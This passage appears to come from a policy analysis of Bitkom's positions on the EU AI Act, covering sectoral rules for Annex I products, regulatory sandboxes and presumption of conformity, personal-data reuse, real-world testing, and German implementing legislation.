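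Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so Bitkom can largely accept her criticism. Bitkom itself wrote in its February paper that extra time "will not fix structural problems" in the rules for products.

As a remedy, Bitkom proposed changing how the Act applies to products covered by Annex I. Manufacturers of products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, have to follow the AI Act directly, alongside the law for their sector. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the AI requirements apply to manufacturers only once lawmakers have built them into the sector's own rules. Bitkom wanted all Annex I products to be treated like those in Section B, and the sectoral rules to be prevented from going beyond the AI Act. In June 2025, it asked for cars to be completely exempt from the high-risk requirements.

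Bitkom used the late standards as evidence for this change too. Manufacturers did not know how the AI standards would fit with those they already followed, and many assessment bodies were not authorised or prepared to check the new requirements. These difficulties are real, but the delay alone does not show that sectoral rules would work better. Someone would have to write the AI requirements into each sector's law and then develop matching standards, which could take longer than finishing the general standards.

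Lawmakers moved only machinery to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards, so the sector may still depend on JTC 21 even though it got the approach Bitkom prefers. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit AI Act duties because sectoral law already protects people at least as well.

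In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), published on the day of the agreement, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management board welcomed the "urgently needed" postponement and expected it to give companies more legal certainty. But she said the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary, and called for extending the approach for machinery to medical devices and radio equipment. The Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B, in a separate reform of the rules for that sector.

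## Bitkom's case for sandboxes and real-world testing

In its June 2025 paper on simplifying the AI Act, Bitkom asked lawmakers to grant a presumption of conformity to any AI system or model that successfully completes a regulatory sandbox. It argued that companies currently get too little in return for the effort of taking part, and that a stronger legal benefit would attract more of them.

### What an exit report is worth

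Besides its exit report, a company leaving a sandbox can ask for written proof of what it did there. Under Article 57(7), reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take these documents "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". (Notified bodies are the outside assessors that check certain products before sale.)

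Suppose the Leipzig company spends eight months in a sandbox, finds that its software ranks older applicants too low, corrects the fault and leaves with a favourable report. It still needs a conformity assessment covering all the requirements. If an authority questions its bias test a year later, the company can produce the report, which the authority has to count in its favour, but the report doesn't settle the matter. With a presumption of conformity, the authority would have to show where the test falls short.

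The present rule helps manufacturers that need an outside assessor more than it helps the Leipzig company, which assesses its own software. A maker of infusion pumps, for example, needs a notified body, which could use the exit report to avoid repeating work.

Lawmakers did not adopt Bitkom's proposal. The European Union rewrote several paragraphs of Article 57 in the 2026 amendment but left paragraph 7 unchanged. On 10 November 2026, the Commission adopted an implementing regulation with common rules for all AI Act sandboxes. According to its recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox "does not grant presumption of conformity" and is not official approval to sell the system. The Commission could hardly have decided otherwise, since an implementing regulation can't change the law it implements.

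### Could an authority vouch for a system?

A harmonised standard goes through public comment and a Commission review, and any company may use it. A presumption of conformity for a product that has completed a sandbox would depend on one national authority's view of that product, so it would be more like a certificate than a standard. The authority would need to know the product well.

In May 2025, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) and the Hessian digital ministry began a seven-month pilot to simulate an AI Act sandbox. They published the results in April 2026 in *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. Two medical device companies took part, and the sandbox phase lasted about five months. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that met the legal requirements, so there was no technical testing. The participants worked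 on legal questions instead, especially how the AI Act overlaps with the rules on medical devices and data protection. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

The organisers found the pilot fruitful, but it would have been a poor basis for a presumption of conformity, because the authorities could explain what the law required of the two products but could not say whether the finished products would comply. Bitkom doesn't define a "successful exit", so it is unclear whether these two companies would have qualified.

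In *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* ("how can AI sandboxes fulfil their potential under the AI Act?"), the appliedAI Institute for Europe presents sandboxes as a strategic tool for learning and considers it a mistake to see them as "compliance boosters". The organisers of the German pilot also prioritise learning. They would admit only companies with a legal question that matters to many others and that a lawyer could not simply answer. On this view, a project can succeed even if it shows that the product does not comply. A presumption of conformity could undermine this purpose by giving companies a reason to bring easy cases.

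A narrower version of Bitkom's proposal would be easier to defend. The pilot's organisers suggest that sandboxes could serve products at different stages, including a final technical check shortly before a product is ready. An authority could perhaps then grant a presumption of conformity for the requirements it had actually tested. The Leipzig company might get the presumption for data quality but not for cybersecurity, and would lose it after significantly changing the software. Bitkom's proposal has no such limits. It also covers AI models, although the Commission, not national authorities, supervises general-purpose models.

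In the same paper, Bitkom also wants to abolish the authorities' right to demand an AI system's source code, partly because it thinks they lack the technical means and resources to keep the code safe. The two requests don't strictly conflict, since companies could still show their code voluntarily in a sandbox. But if the authorities are as poorly equipped as Bitkom believes, it is harder to justify giving their judgement as much legal weight as the proposal would.

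Bitkom does not discuss who would be liable if an authority's assessment were wrong. If the Leipzig company left the sandbox with a presumption of conformity and its software then rejected qualified applicants with foreign names, the company would probably still face claims for damages, because the presumption does not rule them out. National law would determine whether the applicants could also sue the state. The authority would have to disprove its own earlier assessment before it could act against the company, and officials who had spent months advising on the product might be reluctant to do so.

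The European Parliamentary Research Service warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) that some national authorities may have more resources than others, and that companies might choose less strict sandboxes. A presumption of conformity would make less strict sandboxes more tempting, because companies can sell a product with the CE marking throughout the EU. The implementing regulation provides for common selection criteria, shared templates and mutual recognition of results. These should make procedures more alike, but they can't give every authority the same expertise.

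Sandboxes could also distort competition. The pilot's organisers expect that there will not be room for every interested project, and they left open how to prevent such distortion. If a sandbox admitted the Leipzig company's main competitor but not the Leipzig company, only the competitor could get the presumption. Under the present rule, the competitor would gain the smaller advantage of advice and a useful report.

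Bitkom is right that sandboxes have to offer companies something, but they may not need a presumption of conformity to attract applicants. The companies in the pilot mainly wanted guidance on the rules and benefited from contact with experts at several authorities. In a 2024 Bitkom survey, 69% of companies in Germany said they needed help with the AI Act, which also suggests a demand for advice. Neither finding shows how many companies would do months of sandbox work to get advice.

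### Reusing personal data

Bitkom's other main demand concerns personal data that companies already hold. Suppose the Leipzig company has thousands of CVs from earlier recruitment rounds. The applicants sent them to get a job, and data protection law restricts using them for a new purpose such as developing software.

Article 59 of the AI Act makes such reuse easier inside a sandbox, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, energy, transport and public services. The company must show that it needs the data to meet the high-risk requirements and that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards.

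Bitkom wants to drop the public interest condition in Article 59, so that companies could reuse their data to test and improve AI systems of any kind "under strong privacy safeguards". It complained that the article leaves out cybersecurity, defence, economic resilience, education, food safety and agriculture. Some cybersecurity projects may already qualify, because the article covers the resilience of critical infrastructure. Defence is an odd example, since the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence.

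Bitkom describes Article 59 as if it prohibited all other reuse in sandboxes, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU institutions, reads it differently. In his *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of March 2026, he pointed out that Article 59 has special rules for public-interest systems, while other sandbox projects still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The Leipzig company could therefore ask the applicants for consent, or try to show that its interest in testing the software outweighs their interests. Bitkom's change would spare it this work and the risk of getting the legal basis wrong.

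The burden would fall on the applicants. Under Article 59, a project's public benefit is part of the justification for using people's data in a way they did not expect. Without that condition, a company's commercial interest could be enough. Much would depend on the safeguards, which Bitkom does not specify.

The Leipzig company may not need Article 59 to check for bias. A separate rule in the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to companies that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models. Bitkom had asked lawmakers to require only that the processing be "necessary", but they kept "strictly necessary". They also left Article 59 unchanged.

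The EDPS asked the Commission to state in the implementing regulation's recitals that sandbox projects outside Article 59 need their own legal basis. The final recitals omit this statement, but the requirement follows from the AI Act. The recitals do call for data protection authorities to supervise any personal data processing in a sandbox, and for authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part where appropriate.

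### An EU-level sandbox and tests on public roads

The AI chapter of Bitkom's February 2026 position paper, *Digital Omnibus*, welcomed the Commission's proposals for an EU-level sandbox, closer cooperation between national sandboxes and a new legal basis for real-world testing. Lawmakers included all three in the amendment. The chapter did not repeat the demand for a presumption of conformity after a sandbox.

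The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may now set up a sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, but it is not required to. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. If the Leipzig company builds its software on another firm's language model, it will have to apply to a national sandbox. Small and medium-sized companies get priority in the EU-level sandbox, but relatively few are likely to develop their own general-purpose models.

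National authorities coordinate their sandboxes through the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Bitkom proposed going further by having the AI Office mediate within three months when authorities disagree about the law, and by letting companies take unresolved disputes to the Office. This would matter to a company that followed one authority's advice in a sandbox and then met a different interpretation in another country.

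The new legal basis, Article 60a, lets each member state permit real-world tests outside a sandbox for products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. These tests check whether a product's AI meets the Act's high-risk requirements. Bitkom expected the article to help mainly with autonomous vehicles. A carmaker could, for example, test an AI driving system on public roads before the high-risk requirements become part of vehicle law.

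A country that wants to allow such tests must first adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. The carmaker then has to agree a testing plan with the responsible authority, so it can't treat a lack of reply as approval, as it could under Article 60. Authorities must also cooperate to remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure. The usual six-month limit and the rules on informed consent apply. Passengers can easily give consent, but it is less clear how the consent rules apply to a pedestrian crossing the road.

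The usefulness of Article 60a therefore depends on national governments. If Germany adopts a framework and France doesn't, the carmaker can use the article only on the German side of the border. Sandboxes are stricter in one respect, since companies may test Section B products there only to the extent that the sector's own law already includes the AI Act's requirements, according to the implementing regulation's recitals.

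### Bitkom's requests in Germany

Sandboxes played only a small part in Bitkom's lobbying on the German law that puts the AI Act into effect. Pawelczyk's statement to the Bundestag in March 2026 concentrated on dividing powers between authorities and avoiding stricter rules than in other countries. He mentioned sandboxes once, when he proposed confidential talks about new products between companies and the authority that could make sandbox procedures faster and more efficient. By contrast, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Fetic, 2026), a statement for the same hearing, gave a whole chapter to making sandboxes ambitious.

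According to KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary for the association's members, the government's bill kept the AI Act's rule that a real-world test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. On 11 June 2026, the day the Bundestag passed the law, Susanne Dehmel welcomed the law in Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), mainly because companies would now know which authority is responsible for what.

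Bitkom made more detailed requests about the draft Bundeserprobungsgesetz ("federal experimentation act"), which is not part of the AI Act's implementation. The draft would allow limited trials of new technologies, services and administrative procedures under real conditions. For example, a town might try using AI for a first check of permit applications.

In *Bundeserprobungsgesetz* (May 2026), Bitkom supported the draft law but objected that it set no clear deadline for approving a trial. It asked for either a decision within about three months or automatic approval of trials in low-risk areas if the authority did not respond. The AI Act's 30-day rule is more generous because it applies even to high-risk systems. An overworked authority could let a harmful trial through without reading the application, which is a good reason to limit automatic approval to low-risk areas.

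Ideally, Bitkom wanted a positive evaluation of a trial to trigger a change in the law automatically. At a minimum, it wanted the responsible authorities to be required to announce within six months of the evaluation whether the law would change. The second request is easier to support, since a trial in one town may not show that a rule is unnecessary everywhere. Requiring an announcement would also help get lessons from AI Act sandboxes to the people who write the rules, a problem the German pilot left open. Authorities have to publish annual reports on these sandboxes, but lawmakers have no duty to respond to them.

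The draft's general clause would speed up procedures but would not allow exceptions to substantive legal requirements. Bitkom therefore wanted more exemptions written into sector-specific laws. Such exemptions could relax German rules but not the AI Act, because national law can't override an EU regulation. The town's AI system would still have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements if they applied to it.

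EU governments are also encouraging experimentation more generally. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council announced a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds on 4 December 2026. Under the recommendation, member states should keep the administrative burden low, but what a company receives when it leaves an AI Act sandbox does not change.

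### Who can take part, and when

Under the implementing regulation, small and medium-sized companies have priority in AI Act sandboxes and take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Authorities may charge larger companies the actual cost of the service. Companies can appeal if an authority turns them down. These rules probably help a small company more than a presumption of conformity would, because it could get the presumption only after winning a place.

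Timing may be a bigger problem. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox. The Commission encourages earlier pilots, but they are optional. If Germany opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the Leipzig company spends eight months there, it will leave in April 2028, four months after the rules for Annex III systems take effect. An infusion pump maker on the same schedule would leave four months before the rules for Annex I products apply.

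The Leipzig company could also skip the sandbox and start selling its software before 2 December 2027. The exemption for existing systems would then cover that version, so the company might see little reason to spend eight months learning how to meet the high-risk requirements.
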